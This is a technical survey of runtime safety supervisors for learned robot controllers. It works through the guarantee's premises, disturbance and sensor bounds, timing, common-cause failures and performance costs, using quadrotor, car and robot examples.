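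A disturbance bound can be false in one region and still hold in another. Suppose the supervisor assumes a disturbance of at most 1.5 m/s², but below 0.4 metres the air pushes the craft down at 3 m/s². The bound still holds wherever $V = 0.4$, so if the fallback policy takes over before $V$ falls below 0.4, the craft never enters the rough air.

The fallback policy may also be right even if the bound is wrong. For a quadrotor descending near the floor, the best response is full thrust under any disturbance bound, and the bound only determines how early the supervisor has to apply it. Fisac and colleagues also chose the action with the largest predicted increase in $V$ because it leaves more room for model error, although a smaller correction of the proposed action would have been enough in theory. Finally, the real disturbance will not always push in the worst direction.

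However, this reply works only if the supervisor detects the problem in time. If the craft enters the rough air at 1 m/s, it needs 0.17 metres to stop and does not hit the floor. At 1.7 m/s, $V$ is still positive when the craft reaches 0.4 metres, so the supervisor classifies the state as safe. But the craft now needs 0.48 metres to stop, so it will hit the floor even if the fallback policy takes over at once. If the air accelerated the craft downward at more than 6 m/s², full thrust could not stop it at any speed.

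The fan experiment was a relatively favourable case because the disturbance grew as the aircraft descended, which gave some warning. Switching on the fan also violated the assumption that the disturbance at each state stays the same over time. The Gaussian process still counted earlier measurements in calm air as evidence that the air was calm. Fisac's group suggests giving recent data more weight when conditions change slowly, but a fan starts abruptly. The local confidence was therefore a useful alarm in this flight, but there is no reason to think its value was an accurate probability.

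### Discarding what the measurements rule out

Set-membership estimation avoids probabilities altogether. The designer specifies a range for each unknown parameter and a bound on the remaining disturbance, and the supervisor discards every parameter value that could not have produced the measurements. Suppose the quadrotor's braking at full thrust is a constant somewhere between 4 and 7 m/s², and wind can change the measured value by up to 0.5 m/s² in either direction:

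| Measured braking (m/s²) | Values consistent with this measurement | Values still possible |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 4.0 to 7.0 |
| 5.2 | 4.7 to 5.7 | 4.7 to 5.7 |
| 5.9 | 5.4 to 6.4 | 5.4 to 5.7 |

After two measurements, the guaranteed braking has risen from 3.5 to 4.9 m/s², and the stopping height at 3 m/s has dropped from 1.29 to 0.92 metres. The supervisor still allows for the full wind of 0.5 m/s².

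Didier, Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Adaptive Model Predictive Safety Certification for Learning-based Control*, combine this method with a supervisor that plans its fallback at every step. Their system is linear:

$$x_{k+1} = A(\theta)x_k + B(\theta)u_k + w_k,$$

where $\theta$ contains the unknown parameters and $w_k$ is a disturbance in a known set $\mathcal{W}$. At each step, the set of possible parameters becomes

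$$\Theta_k = \Theta_{k-1} \cap \{\theta : x_k - A(\theta)x_{k-1} - B(\theta)u_{k-1} \in \mathcal{W}\}.$$

The shape of this set can become more complicated with every measurement, so the software can replace the set with a box that contains it.

The supervisor accepts a plan only if it works for every parameter in $\Theta_k$. Discarding parameters only removes requirements, so a plan that was valid before the update is still valid afterwards. The set of states with a valid plan can therefore grow but never shrink, which is the sense in which Didier and colleagues prove that performance does not decrease. An update never reduces the freedom the supervisor can give the learned controller, but it doesn't necessarily make the controller better at its task.

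The proof requires that the true parameters lie in the initial set and stay constant. Suppose that, after the two measurements in the table, wear reduces the braking to 5.0 m/s², a value the supervisor has already ruled out. If the next measurement is 5.3, it is consistent with the remaining range, and the supervisor does not detect the change. If it is 4.7, no possible value is left, which proves that one of the assumptions is false. The set can therefore stay non-empty for some time after an assumption fails. Fisac's supervisor could widen its bound again after the overconfident estimate, whereas this one never restores a value it has ruled out.

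Didier's group tested the method on simulated chains of masses connected by springs and dampers. The stiffness of each spring was unknown, between 0.05 and 0.25, and all positions and velocities had to stay within ±2.3. A chain of three masses has six state variables, and a chain of eight has 16. The simulations lasted 30 seconds, or 150 steps. The table shows the share of the permitted states for which the supervisor could find a valid plan:

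| | 3 masses | 8 masses |
|---|---|---|
| Before any measurements | 62% | 24% |
| After estimating the springs | 75% | 48% |
| After also enlarging the terminal set | 79% | 53% |
| Earlier supervisor with a fixed bound | 38% | Not computable |

For the larger chain, estimating the springs doubled the safe set. Using earlier plans to enlarge the terminal set, as Wabersich and Zeilinger had done for their fixed-bound supervisor, added a little more. In the three-mass simulation, the adaptive supervisor kept the system within its limits and intervened less often than the fixed-bound one, which must treat every possible spring error as a disturbance.

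These results show that the method can work with far more state variables than a grid allows. However, the true spring constants were within the assumed range by design, so the simulations did not test what happens if the initial set is wrong. Computation time is also still a limitation. The three-mass problem took an average of 6 milliseconds per step, but the eight-mass problem took 340, which is too slow for a supervisor that had to choose a new action every 200 milliseconds.

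## The guarantee premise by premise

The supervisor's guarantee is the conclusion of a short argument:

1. The system starts in the robust safe set.
2. Every disturbance lies within the disturbance bound.
3. The supervisor knows the state.
4. The check and the fallback policy run in time and as specified.
5. The failure set contains the harms that matter.

Therefore, none of these harms occurs.

The argument is valid, so the guarantee is as reliable as its premises. The fan experiment showed how the disturbance bound can fail, and each of the other premises can fail too.

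### Why the learned controller does not appear

If all the premises hold, the system never leaves the robust safe set, because every action the supervisor permits and the fallback policy both keep it there. The set contains no failure state, so none of the harms occurs.

No premise mentions the learned controller, which could be badly trained or even hostile. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, a theoretical draft, prove this for a controller that knows the true state, all the noise so far and the supervisor's complete list of permitted actions. Their version allows for error:

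$$P(\text{violation}) \le \Gamma + \sum_t \varepsilon_t + \eta.$$

$\Gamma$ is the probability that the true state ever lies outside the supervisor's region of possible states. $\varepsilon_t$ is the probability that the check at step $t$ permits an action that is unsafe for some state in that region, and $\eta$ is the remaining risk that the design-time proof does not hold. Replacing the learned controller, even in the middle of a run, changes none of these terms.

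The result requires that the controller has no route to the motors that bypasses the check. The check must also be reliable for all the actions it might permit, taken together. Suppose a statistical test wrongly approves each unsafe action with a probability of 5 per cent, and the controller proposes one unsafe action after another until one passes. If the errors are independent, an unsafe action passes with a probability of 40 per cent within 10 attempts and 92 per cent within 50. The controller need not be adversarial for this to happen, because many planners routinely try again after a rejection. Wan and colleagues also warn against waiving the check when the controller reports high confidence, since a faulty controller might always do so.

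### Starting inside the safe set

A designer can usually satisfy the first premise by starting the machine at rest, or by waiting until the check succeeds before handing over control. The harder case is when a change in the surroundings suddenly puts the machine outside the set.

The quadrotor with 6 m/s² of braking and a disturbance of up to 1.5 m/s² is safe when it is 1.2 metres above the floor and descending at 3 m/s, because it needs at most 1.0 metre to stop. If somebody then slides a table half a metre high underneath it, only 0.7 metres remain. The quadrotor needs 0.75 metres even in still air, so it will hit the table even though every earlier check was correct.

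The designer can include such changes in the model. If a table might appear at any time, the supervisor must prevent the quadrotor from descending at 3 m/s below 1.5 metres. This restores the guarantee for tables of that height, but it restricts every flight to guard against a rare event. The designer can also plan for recovery. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025), which treats linear systems, requires a supervisor to satisfy the constraints and to provide certified recovery after perturbations. Recovery is useful when a room has become too warm, but it cannot undo a collision.

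### Knowing the state

Real sensors measure only some of the state variables, and never exactly. Suppose the quadrotor's sensors report a height of 1.05 metres and a descent speed of 3 m/s. The supervisor classifies this state as safe with 5 centimetres to spare. If the true height is 0.95 metres and the true speed is 3.2 m/s, the craft needs 1.14 metres to stop, and no policy can guarantee its safety.

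The remedy is to check every state consistent with the measurements. If the measured height can be off by 0.1 metres and the measured speed by 0.2 m/s, the supervisor must require a height reading of at least 1.24 metres when the measured descent speed is 3 m/s. Supervisors that work this way are called output-feedback filters. They contain an observer, a program that predicts the next state with the model and corrects the prediction with each new measurement. A robust observer also calculates an upper limit on its error.

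*Robust Predictive Output-Feedback Safety Filter for Uncertain Nonlinear Control Systems* (Brunke, Zhou and Schoellig, 2022) adds such an observer to a supervisor that plans its fallback at every step. In the paper's example, each step multiplies the error limit by 0.67 and adds an allowance for new noise, so the limit levels off at about three times the allowance. The plan leaves room for the estimation error and for drift from the planned path. If a plan exists at the start and the initial error limit is correct, the true state satisfies the constraints at every later step.

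The test used a simulated weight attached to a nonlinear spring. The supervisor measured only the position, with an error of up to 0.01, and had to infer the velocity. The position had to stay within ±0.85, and the weight started at 0.79, moving outwards. Without the supervisor, the proposed action, a sine wave, pushed the weight past the limits immediately. With the supervisor, the weight stayed within them for all 60 steps, or 15 seconds, even when it came close to the edge. This single run illustrates the theorem, but it provides little evidence about how the supervisor would perform with real sensors, because the supervisor knew the starting state exactly and the simulation kept the measurement error within its bound.

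van Wijk, Molnar and colleagues (2026), in *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions*, start from a known fallback policy instead. Their supervisor simulates the fallback from the estimated state and requires a safety envelope around the simulated path. They prove that a safe action within the actuators' limits then always exists, which earlier barrier-function methods for estimated states had assumed. However, their model contains no disturbances, and in the general case the envelope grows exponentially with the simulated time. If errors grow at a rate of 1 per second, an error of 1 centimetre becomes 7 centimetres after two seconds and about 1.5 metres after five.

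An altimeter that reads too low is harmless because it only makes the supervisor brake early, but one that reads too high can cause a crash. *Functional Observers for Output-Feedback Safety with High-Order Control Barrier Functions* (2026) proves that only errors in the dangerous direction need a limit, so an altimeter that may read up to 30 centimetres too low but at most 5 centimetres too high needs a margin of only 5 centimetres. For random noise, *Output-Feedback Safe Control of Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems with Chance Constraints* (2026) uses a Kalman filter, a standard observer for such noise, and guarantees safety with an explicit probability.

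No software can compensate for sensors that fail to distinguish a safe state from a dangerous one. Consider an action that is safe in state A but not in state B. Let $\alpha$ be the probability that the supervisor wrongly permits it in B, and $\beta$ the probability that it needlessly rejects it in A. Wan and colleagues prove that

$$\alpha + \beta + \delta \ge 1,$$

where $\delta$ measures how well the sensors can tell the two states apart, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). If $\delta$ is 0 and the supervisor may permit the action in B at most 1 per cent of the time, it can permit it in A at most 1 per cent of the time as well. With a $\delta$ of 0.3, the figure rises to 31 per cent. The supervisor can still keep the machine safe by permitting only actions that are safe in both states, or by using the fallback policy if it works in both. It then loses performance, which better sensors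 could recover.

The limit on sensor error remains an assumption, like the disturbance bound. As with learned disturbance bounds, if several limits each hold 95 per cent of the time, they all hold together less often. An engineer can measure an altimeter's error, but when a vision system misses an obstacle entirely, the error has no useful upper limit.

### Acting in time

Many proofs assume the supervisor acts continuously, but a computer holds each command until the next check. Liu, Xiao and Belta (2025) write in *Sampling-Aware Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical and Finite-Time Constrained Control* that a supervisor that is safe in continuous time may become unsafe for this reason. They calculate how much the barrier function could change before the next check and include that change in the constraint. For example, if checks are a tenth of a second apart, a quadrotor descending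 at 3 m/s falls 30 centimetres between them. Gravity and the worst disturbance can accelerate it by at most 11.3 m/s², which adds up to 6 centimetres. If the supervisor allows for the full 36 centimetres, the craft is also safe between checks. This largely answers the objection for machines with known limits on their acceleration.

Late answers are harder to deal with. *Physical AI* points out that the machine and its surroundings keep moving during sensing and computation, so an action can be out of date before the motors carry it out. The descending quadrotor drops 15 centimetres during a 50-millisecond check. The supervisor can allow for a known delay by checking the state the machine will be in when the delay ends. If the delay varies, the supervisor needs a deadline and a command ready before it, such as the next step of a stored plan. Simpler calculations also help, and the set-based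 filters for linear systems mentioned above include a learned approximation that needs less computation and has a bounded safety error.

If the planning problem has no solution, Brunke and colleagues shorten the horizon step by step, as Wabersich and Zeilinger do for nonlinear systems. A numerical solver can still miss a solution to the shorter problem, so it is prudent to store the last valid plan too. A supervisor based only on a barrier function has no such plan, and Fikri's balancing robot ran out of permitted actions in some of the nonlinear tests.

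These replies assume that the software does what the algorithm prescribes. But another program can occupy the processor when the controller needs it, a programmer can get a sign wrong, and the fallback policy cannot brake with a broken motor. Control theory does not cover these failures, so engineers have to address them with software verification and spare hardware.

### Motors slower than the model assumes

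The quadrotor's model assumes that thrust changes the instant the supervisor commands it, but real motors take time to speed up. Suppose the gap between commanded and actual thrust shrinks by 63 per cent every 0.05 seconds. If the craft is descending at 3 m/s with its motors off when the fallback takes over, it needs up to 1.56 metres to stop instead of 1.0.

The disturbance is supposed to cover every error in the model, including this one. When the fallback takes over, the model predicts 6 m/s² of braking while the craft is still in free fall, an error of 15.8 m/s². The error almost vanishes within a quarter of a second, but a constant bound large enough to cover it would exceed the available braking, so no robust safe set would exist. The designer could add thrust to the model as a third state variable, but every model omits some dynamics, and this one would still omit the motors' electrical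 currents, which change even faster.

Di Gregorio, Carnevale and Notarstefano (2026), in *Singular Perturbations for Control Systems Safety*, work out when a designer may leave out the fast part. They split the system into slow variables $x$, such as position and speed, and fast variables $z$, such as motor current:

$$\dot{x} = f(x, z, u), \qquad \epsilon\,\dot{z} = g(z, x, u).$$

A smaller $\epsilon$ means that $z$ reacts faster. The supervisor uses a reduced model in which $z$ has always settled already. Its safety proof carries over to the full system under four main conditions:

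- The fast variables settle exponentially when the slow ones and the command stay fixed.
- $\epsilon$ is below a certain threshold.
- The supervisor satisfies its barrier inequality with a margin to spare.
- The fast variables start close enough to their settled values.

As $\epsilon$ shrinks, the set of safe starting states grows, and in the limit it recovers the safe set of the reduced model.

In simulations at ten motor response speeds, a two-jointed robot arm had to avoid five obstacles under a supervisor that ignored how slowly the motor current responds. The arm stayed within its safety limits when the motors responded quickly enough, but slower motors caused it to break those limits even though the supervisor had a margin.

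The theorem also offers a way to handle solvers that finish late, because an optimisation algorithm that is still improving its answer behaves like a fast variable. In a physics simulator, a six-jointed arm avoided four obstacles near its path while the algorithm continuously adjusted the command without ever solving the problem exactly.

This work only partly answers the objection. To check the conditions, the designer has to know which dynamics the model leaves out and show that they settle, so the theorem doesn't cover dynamics nobody has thought of. The equations also omit outside disturbances, so wind would require an additional margin.

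The theorem also assumes that the command is a smooth function of the slow variables and cannot change too abruptly. A learned controller that jumps between zero and full thrust would keep pushing the motors far from their settled values, and so would a supervisor that switches between the learned controller and the fallback policy. In this setting, the guarantee does require the learned controller's commands to change smoothly, unless the supervisor limits how quickly commands may change. Such a limit would also slow the fallback policy, so the designer would have to make the safe set smaller.

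### A car that blocks an ambulance

In March 2026, a Waymo robotaxi in Austin stopped and blocked the street for about a minute while an ambulance tried to get past on its way to a mass shooting, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that autonomous vehicles in the city have also blocked traffic, ignored police officers and illegally passed school buses. A supervisor whose failure set contains only collisions would allow all of this. It could also cause such a stop itself, because standing still is the usual terminal set for a car.

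One response is to add the missing harm to the failure set. Suppose a car must never block an emergency vehicle for more than 10 seconds. The state then has to include a timer and the emergency vehicle's position, and the terminal set shrinks to places where that vehicle can pass. If an emergency vehicle can arrive at any time, a car limited to 8 m/s may not enter a narrow street more than 80 metres long unless the street has passing places. If the traffic ahead can also stop at any time, the car may not enter any narrow street without passing places. Harms can also conflict. To clear the way, the car might have to drive onto a pavement with pedestrians on it, so someone has to decide which constraint takes priority.

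Hobbs and colleagues distinguish verification, which is checking that engineers built the system right, from validation, which is checking that they built the right system. A proof that a car never enters its failure set is verification, but no theorem can settle the validation question of whether that set contains the harms that matter. Their definition of safety covers injury, pollution and even mission failure, but their mathematics deals only with constraints on the state, and ignoring a police officer is hard to express as such a constraint. If the failure set is incomplete, the guarantee still holds for the harms in the set, but it is narrower than a passenger would expect from the word "safe".

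### Failures with a common cause

It matters whether the supervisor and the learned controller have anything in common only if at least one of the five premises is false. Suppose the controller proposes a dangerous action in one hour out of 1,000, and the supervisor misjudges the state equally often. If these errors are independent, they coincide in about one hour in a million. But if both systems use the same camera and low sun blinds it, the errors may coincide every time, and then the supervisor provides no protection.

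Shared software creates the same problem. *GURU* (2026), a paper on automation in critical systems, reports that the main common-cause concern in digital control for nuclear plants is a software fault present in every identical copy. A second copy of the supervisor would contain the same fault, so the established defence is to use different designs for the same job. Training data can also link the supervisor to the controller. If the supervisor learned its disturbance bound from the same flights as the controller, both have the least data on the same conditions. The supervisor might report high uncertainty in those conditions, but *GURU* notes that such estimates become less reliable when the data differ from the training data.

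Aircraft engineers argue for independence by giving the supervisor separate sources of information. Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, describes a demonstration by the aerospace company Collins in which a neural network steered a taxiing aircraft from camera images. The aviation software standard requires confidence that a program has no unintended functions. Engineers cannot show this for a neural network, because they cannot trace its code back to requirements. They therefore aimed to show that no surprise in the network could affect the aircraft's safety. Three conventional monitors estimated the distance from the centreline, and the system used whichever was most certain:

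| Monitor | Method | Link to the others |
|---|---|---|
| GPS | Adds up the measured velocity | Takes position corrections from the vision monitor |
| Vision | Detects the centreline with conventional image processing | None |
| Inertial | Adds up the measured acceleration | Starts from the best GPS or vision estimate |

The supervisor let the aircraft continue normally, slowed it down or stopped it, depending on the estimate. Slowing down shortened the stopping distance and gave the network time to improve its estimate. The engineers used formal specifications to generate the software that chose between monitors and actions, together with a proof of its correctness. To provoke mistakes, they trained one network only on morning images and tested it at four in the afternoon, and another only on afternoon images and tested it at noon. The supervisor intervened in both cases.

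The tests show that the monitors can catch errors caused by unfamiliar lighting, but the monitors are not fully independent. The vision monitor and the network both rely on images, so fog could cause errors in both at once. An error in the vision monitor can also spread to the other two through the corrections and starting values in the table. Anyone arguing that the monitors are independent has to trace each of these links. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends that an assurance case, the structured argument engineers submit to show that a system is safe, expose its dependencies instead of presenting safety as a single yes or no. Engineers can then see which claims to re-examine when a component changes.

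Cofer also asks whether the monitors and the fallback can be easier to verify than the learned component. For taxiing they probably can, because a few lines of arithmetic turn GPS velocity into a distance from the centreline. But a supervisor that must not block an ambulance has to recognise one, and would probably need its own neural network to do so, trained on much the same images as the controller's.

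## What the guarantee costs in performance

Even when all five premises hold, the guarantee can make a machine slower, force it to take a detour or stop it from reaching its goal. Some of this loss of performance comes from the safety requirement, since a car that must not hit pedestrians cannot drive through a crowd, whatever controls it. The rest comes from conservatism, which means that the supervisor intervenes even when the learned controller's action would have been safe.

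### Measuring the cost

Engineers use four measures, and each leaves something out:

| Measure | What it counts | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the safe set | Share of the permitted states that the supervisor can certify | Whether the machine ever needs the other states |
| Inactive states | Share of states in which the supervisor passes the proposed action | How often the machine visits each state |
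| Intervention rate | Share of steps in a run with a changed action | How much each change matters |
| Lost task return | Drop in the task score | Nothing important, but it depends on the comparison |

For example, suppose the quadrotor with 6 m/s² of braking is 1.5 metres above the floor and descending as fast as its safe set allows. It can reach the floor and stop in 0.8 seconds with a disturbance bound of 1.5 m/s², but needs 1.4 seconds with a bound of 4.5 m/s². A controller that never descends faster than 0.5 m/s is unaffected by the wider bound until it is about 8 centimetres above the floor. The smaller safe set therefore mainly slows tasks that need fast descents.

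A low intervention rate can also be misleading. If a controller has learned to move slowly and stay far from the boundary, the supervisor never intervenes, but the task takes much longer than necessary.

The measured loss of return depends on which controller is used for comparison. *FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with a simulated object that has to stay within ±1 of a central point, although its reward is highest at ±2. The best possible safe controller scored −219.4, and a controller under the paper's learned supervisor scored −220.6. A third controller, whose supervisor ignored the limit on acceleration, scored −187.5 but left the permitted range in every run. The controller under the learned supervisor seems to lose 33 points when compared with this unsafe controller, but it loses only about one compared with the best safe controller.

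### Where conservatism comes from

The quadrotor also shows how different design choices add to the cost. Suppose again that it is 1.5 metres above the floor and that the real disturbance never exceeds 1.5 m/s²:

| Supervisor | Fastest descent allowed (m/s) |
|---|---|
| Best possible | 3.7 |
| Disturbance bound of 3 m/s² | 3.0 |
| Fallback that uses only 80 per cent thrust | 2.0 |
| Plan that must end at rest within 0.5 seconds | 2.25 |
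| Same plan, but it may end in a safe descent of up to 1 m/s | 3.25 |

The second row shows the effect of a wide bound, which the supervisor can often narrow by learning from measurements. The third shows the effect of a weak fallback. In the fourth row, the horizon is too short for the craft to stop from a higher speed. The designer could plan further ahead, but enlarging the terminal set instead, as in the last row, recovers most of the loss.

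A supervisor can also be too cautious because it evaluates an action by what the fallback would do next. Suppose a delivery robot needs five seconds to cross a road, the next car arrives in six, and the fallback always returns to the kerb the robot started from. After three seconds, the robot needs another three to get back, so the supervisor turns it around, even though it could reach the far side in two. Either a fallback that heads for the nearer kerb or a search over later switching times would prevent this. Gatekeeper uses such a search, which is how it intervenes in fewer states than model predictive shielding does.

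Performance also depends on how the designer describes the safe set. Hobbs and colleagues consider a damped mass on a spring whose position and velocity must both stay within ±1. A standard stability argument yields an ellipse that the system never leaves. This ellipse covers 69 per cent of the permitted states, but simulating the same controller from each state shows that about 94 per cent are safe. They warn that simulated paths become more sensitive to noise as they get longer, so some of this gain may disappear on a real machine.

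Parking simulations in Jun and Joa (2026), *Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies*, show how much the length of the horizon can affect performance. A learned policy proposed four manoeuvres, each leading to a different parking space, and the supervisor followed the most likely one as closely as the obstacles allowed. In an open layout, the car stalled in all 50 runs with a one-second horizon and parked in all 50 with a two-second horizon.

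A longer horizon didn't help when a wall blocked the preferred side. The car parked in none of the 50 runs at either horizon, because the supervisor kept it close to a manoeuvre it could not complete. A supervisor that evaluated all four manoeuvres together redirected the car to another space, and it parked in 48 runs with the short horizon and all 50 with the long one. None of the supervised cars hit anything, but the method has no terminal set and does not guarantee recursive feasibility. These runs therefore measure the performance lost to a particular kind of correction, not to a full guarantee.

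### A perfect supervisor costs nothing extra

In principle, all of this conservatism is avoidable. Hsu's review concluded that a supervisor based on the maximal safe set does not reduce the best achievable performance. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) prove in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* that a controller can also learn to reach this performance while the supervisor is in place.

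A supervisor is called perfect if it applies only actions that are certain to keep the machine in the maximal safe set and leaves every such action unchanged. To the learning algorithm, this supervisor is part of the environment, like gravity.

Suppose a machine has three possible actions in some state. A and B are safe and would earn 5 and 3 points in the long run. C would earn 9 but might lead out of the safe set. The supervisor replaces C with A or B, so proposing C earns 5 or 3 points. The most the controller can earn is 5, which is also the most that any safe controller can earn. In general, if $Q(s,a)$ is the long-run value of carrying out action $a$ in state $s$, and $\phi(s,a)$ is the action the supervisor applies when the controller proposes $a$, then

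$$\max_{a \in \mathcal{A}} Q\big(s, \phi(s,a)\big) = \max_{a \in \mathcal{A}_{\text{safe}}(s)} Q(s,a).$$

The left side describes a learner whose every proposal passes through the supervisor, and the right side describes one that chooses only among safe actions. The two sides are equal in every state, so both learners face the same problem and have the same best score. A controller that scores within 1 point of the best possible under supervision is therefore within 1 point of the best safe controller. Any learning algorithm that converges on ordinary problems of this type also converges here, provided it still explores enough.

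The theorem covers the controller and supervisor together. If the supervisor replaces C with A, a controller that always proposes C is optimal, although it would be dangerous without the supervisor.

Real supervisors fall short of this ideal because their safe sets are smaller than the maximal one. The same reasoning applies, but the best supervised controller is only the best among those that use actions the supervisor might apply. The performance loss that remains after training is the value of the safe options that the supervisor excludes. For the quadrotor in the table, that could mean descending at 2 m/s instead of 3.7 m/s. The proof also assumes that the supervisor stays the same during training, so it does not directly cover one that updates its disturbance bound in flight.

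Oh and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated car with two tasks: driving to a goal between pillars, and circling as fast as possible inside a square of walls. One supervisor simulated a learned fallback for up to 100 steps and allowed an action only if the car could come to a stop. Controllers trained under it had no violations in five training runs per task. They scored as well as a standard learning algorithm on the first task and better on the second.

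This is good evidence that a supervisor need not reduce performance, but the setting was favourable. The supervisor ran its checks in the simulator, so it had no model error to allow for. The absence of violations also applies only to the controller's own training, which took 100,000 to 150,000 steps, after the fallback had needed two million steps of training.

### A bound that allows an infinite loss

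Jun and Joa try to limit the loss for any supervisor, perfect or not. They prove a bound that compares the supervised policy $\tilde\pi$ with the original policy $\pi$:

$$J(\tilde\pi) \ge J(\pi) - \frac{\sqrt{2}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\sqrt{\delta}.$$

$J$ is the expected total reward, where a reward $t$ steps in the future is multiplied by $\gamma^t$. $\epsilon$ is the most that a single action can raise or lower long-run reward compared with the original policy's average choice. $\delta$ is a limit on the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two policies, which is zero if both choose actions with the same probabilities and grows as they differ.

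With $\gamma = 0.99$, $\epsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the bound allows a loss of 1,400. If each reward is between 0 and 1, the discounted total cannot exceed 100, so the bound rules out no possible loss. It would do so only if $\delta$ were below about 0.00005.

Much of this looseness comes from the proof. It relies on a standard result, the performance difference lemma, which gives a tighter limit when applied directly:

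$$J(\pi) - J(\tilde\pi) \le \frac{\sqrt{2}\,\epsilon\,\sqrt{\delta}}{1-\gamma}.$$

With the same numbers, this allows a loss of 14. The published limit is larger by a factor of $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, which is 99 here. When $\gamma$ is less than one half, this factor is below 1 and the real loss can exceed the published limit. Suppose a machine has one state and two actions, with rewards of 1 and 0. The original policy chooses each action half the time, and the supervisor reduces the better action's share to 40 per cent. With $\gamma = 0.1$, the real loss is 0.11, but the published limit is only 0.012. Robots usually learn with a $\gamma$ close to 1, so in practice this error matters less than the looseness of the limit.

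A more serious problem is that $\delta$ is often infinite. Learned policies typically draw their actions from a continuous range, so the probability of drawing any particular action is zero. If the supervisor always applies one particular action in some state, the divergence there is infinite, and the theorem gives no finite bound on the loss. The same happens if the original policy is deterministic and the supervisor changes its action.

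Jun and Joa assume that $\delta$ is finite, but their method conflicts with this assumption. They represent the supervisor's output as a bell curve around the chosen trajectory and let its width shrink to zero. Each tenfold reduction in the variance adds about 1.15 to the divergence for every dimension of the trajectory, so the divergence grows without limit.

The divergence can be finite if the machine chooses from a short list of actions. But if the original policy would have chosen the supervisor's action 1 per cent of the time, $\delta$ is 4.6, and even the tighter limit on the loss is about 300.

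The intervention rate leads to a bound without this problem. If the supervisor changes a share $p$ of the actions, with later steps discounted in the same way as rewards, the performance difference lemma gives

$$J(\pi) - J(\tilde\pi) \le \frac{2p\,\epsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, $\epsilon = 1$ and overrides in 1 per cent of steps, the loss is at most 2. This bound stays finite however abrupt the overrides are. But $\epsilon$ must be at least as large as the loss from the worst override, and a single override that permanently keeps a robot from its goal could reduce the return by up to 100 points. No bound of this kind can rule out the parking supervisor's failure at the wall.

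The parking experiment does not test the published bound either. The original policy scored 528 without obstacles, while the supervised versions scored between 186 and 382 with them. Part of the gap therefore comes from driving around obstacles, which any safe controller would have to do. No value of $\delta$ is reported for these runs.

### Learning under supervision

A designer can train a controller alone and add the supervisor later, or train it with the supervisor in place. Training with the supervisor avoids crashes but also changes what the controller learns.

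Overrides hide the difference between bad actions. In the earlier barrier-function example, the supervisor replaces every action below −0.8 with −0.8. Proposals of −1 and −2 then produce the same result and reward, so the learning algorithm gets no signal favoring the milder one. The controller may come to rely on the correction, as did the pendulum controllers that learned only from corrected commands. This does not matter while the supervisor is working, but it makes a supervisor failure more dangerous. A penalty for overrides restores the missing signal, but it also makes the controller avoid some actions that would have been useful.

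Supervision can make learning slower or faster. It slowed learning in the first quadrotor flight, but in the circling task of Oh and colleagues, controllers learned considerably faster under the supervisor that simulated the fallback. The reward for speed repeatedly led the car towards the walls, and the supervisor prevented many failed attempts. The effect was smaller in the task with the pillars, where the direct route was often safe anyway.

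The main advantage of training under supervision is that the controller can adapt. It can learn to take a slightly wider turn, for instance, if a tighter one always ends in an override. Zhang and colleagues measured this in the same circling task by removing one part of their method at a time:

| Training of the controller | Return | Safe runs |
|---|---|---|
| Together with the supervisor | 19.2 | 100% |
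| From scratch, under the finished supervisor | 18.5 | 100% |
| Without passing its actions through the supervisor | 9.0 | 98.4% |

Without training through the supervisor, the controller lost more than half its return. Each row reports only three training runs, and results varied widely in the last row, but the difference is large. The second row shows that a finished supervisor can be reused for a new controller with little loss of performance.

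This supervisor is itself a neural network trained on the controller's experience. It lacks the formal guarantee that is supposed to hold for any controller, so safety can drop, as it does in the last row. The paper suggests that a controller that never adapts proposes more unsafe actions, which makes it harder to train a good supervisor.

In another experiment, a simulated humanoid robot with 29 joints learned to walk without entering areas reserved for people. The supervised robot stayed out of them in 99.95 per cent of runs, compared with 80 per cent for an unsupervised robot, and kept 97 per cent of the unsupervised return. When the robot was pushed at the start of each run, supervision raised the share of safe runs from 22 to 85 per cent but reduced the return from 123 to 80, because the robot often gave up its balance to fall away from the protected area. A simpler supervisor, which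 corrected only the walking speed and direction, kept the robot safe in 84.5 per cent of these runs with a return of 115. The first supervisor therefore lost much more return to keep the robot safe slightly more often, although it also limited how far the robot intruded in runs where all the methods failed.

### A supervisor added too late

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Safety into Competence*, compared the two approaches in a game between four-legged robots. Each robot tries to cross the opponent's line and loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. One controller trained with a learned supervisor in place. Four others learned safety through their training objectives, for example through penalties, and played both without a supervisor and with the same supervisor added afterwards. The table shows the share of games won in simulation, in a symmetric game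 and in one with an attacker and a defender:

| Safety during training | Symmetric: alone | Symmetric: supervisor added | Attack and defence: alone | Attack and defence: supervisor added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Episode ends at a violation | 56.0% | 51.3% | 68.1% | 46.0% |
| Fixed penalty | 52.8% | 53.5% | 51.4% | 41.6% |
| Adaptive penalty | 37.2% | 44.6% | 63.0% | 49.5% |
| Limit on expected violations | 37.6% | 40.5% | 22.3% | 30.6% |
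| Supervisor in place | – | 76.5% | – | 77.5% |

The paper states that adding the supervisor changed win rates by at most 7.4 percentage points, but this is true only of the symmetric game. In attack and defence, the win rate of the best of the four controllers fell by 22 percentage points with the supervisor, even though an unsafe move loses the game immediately. According to Wu and colleagues, controllers that have never trained with the supervisor keep proposing unsafe actions, and the frequent interventions disrupt their play.

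The comparison isolates the effect of adaptation less cleanly than the circling experiment does, because the controllers also differed in their training objectives. The supervisor was imperfect too, and the robot trained with it still broke a safety rule in 10 to 12 per cent of games.

Competition adds a disadvantage that a robot acting alone does not face. A robust supervisor has to allow for every move the opponent might make, so a reckless opponent could gain ground by charging at a robot that must give way. Wu and colleagues prove that perfect supervision leaves no such weakness if both players take only safe actions, but the theorem does not cover a reckless opponent. In their symmetric tournament, which included unsupervised players, the strongest opponent won 11 per cent more of its games against the supervised robot than it lost. For the other methods, the margin was between 54 and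 75 per cent.

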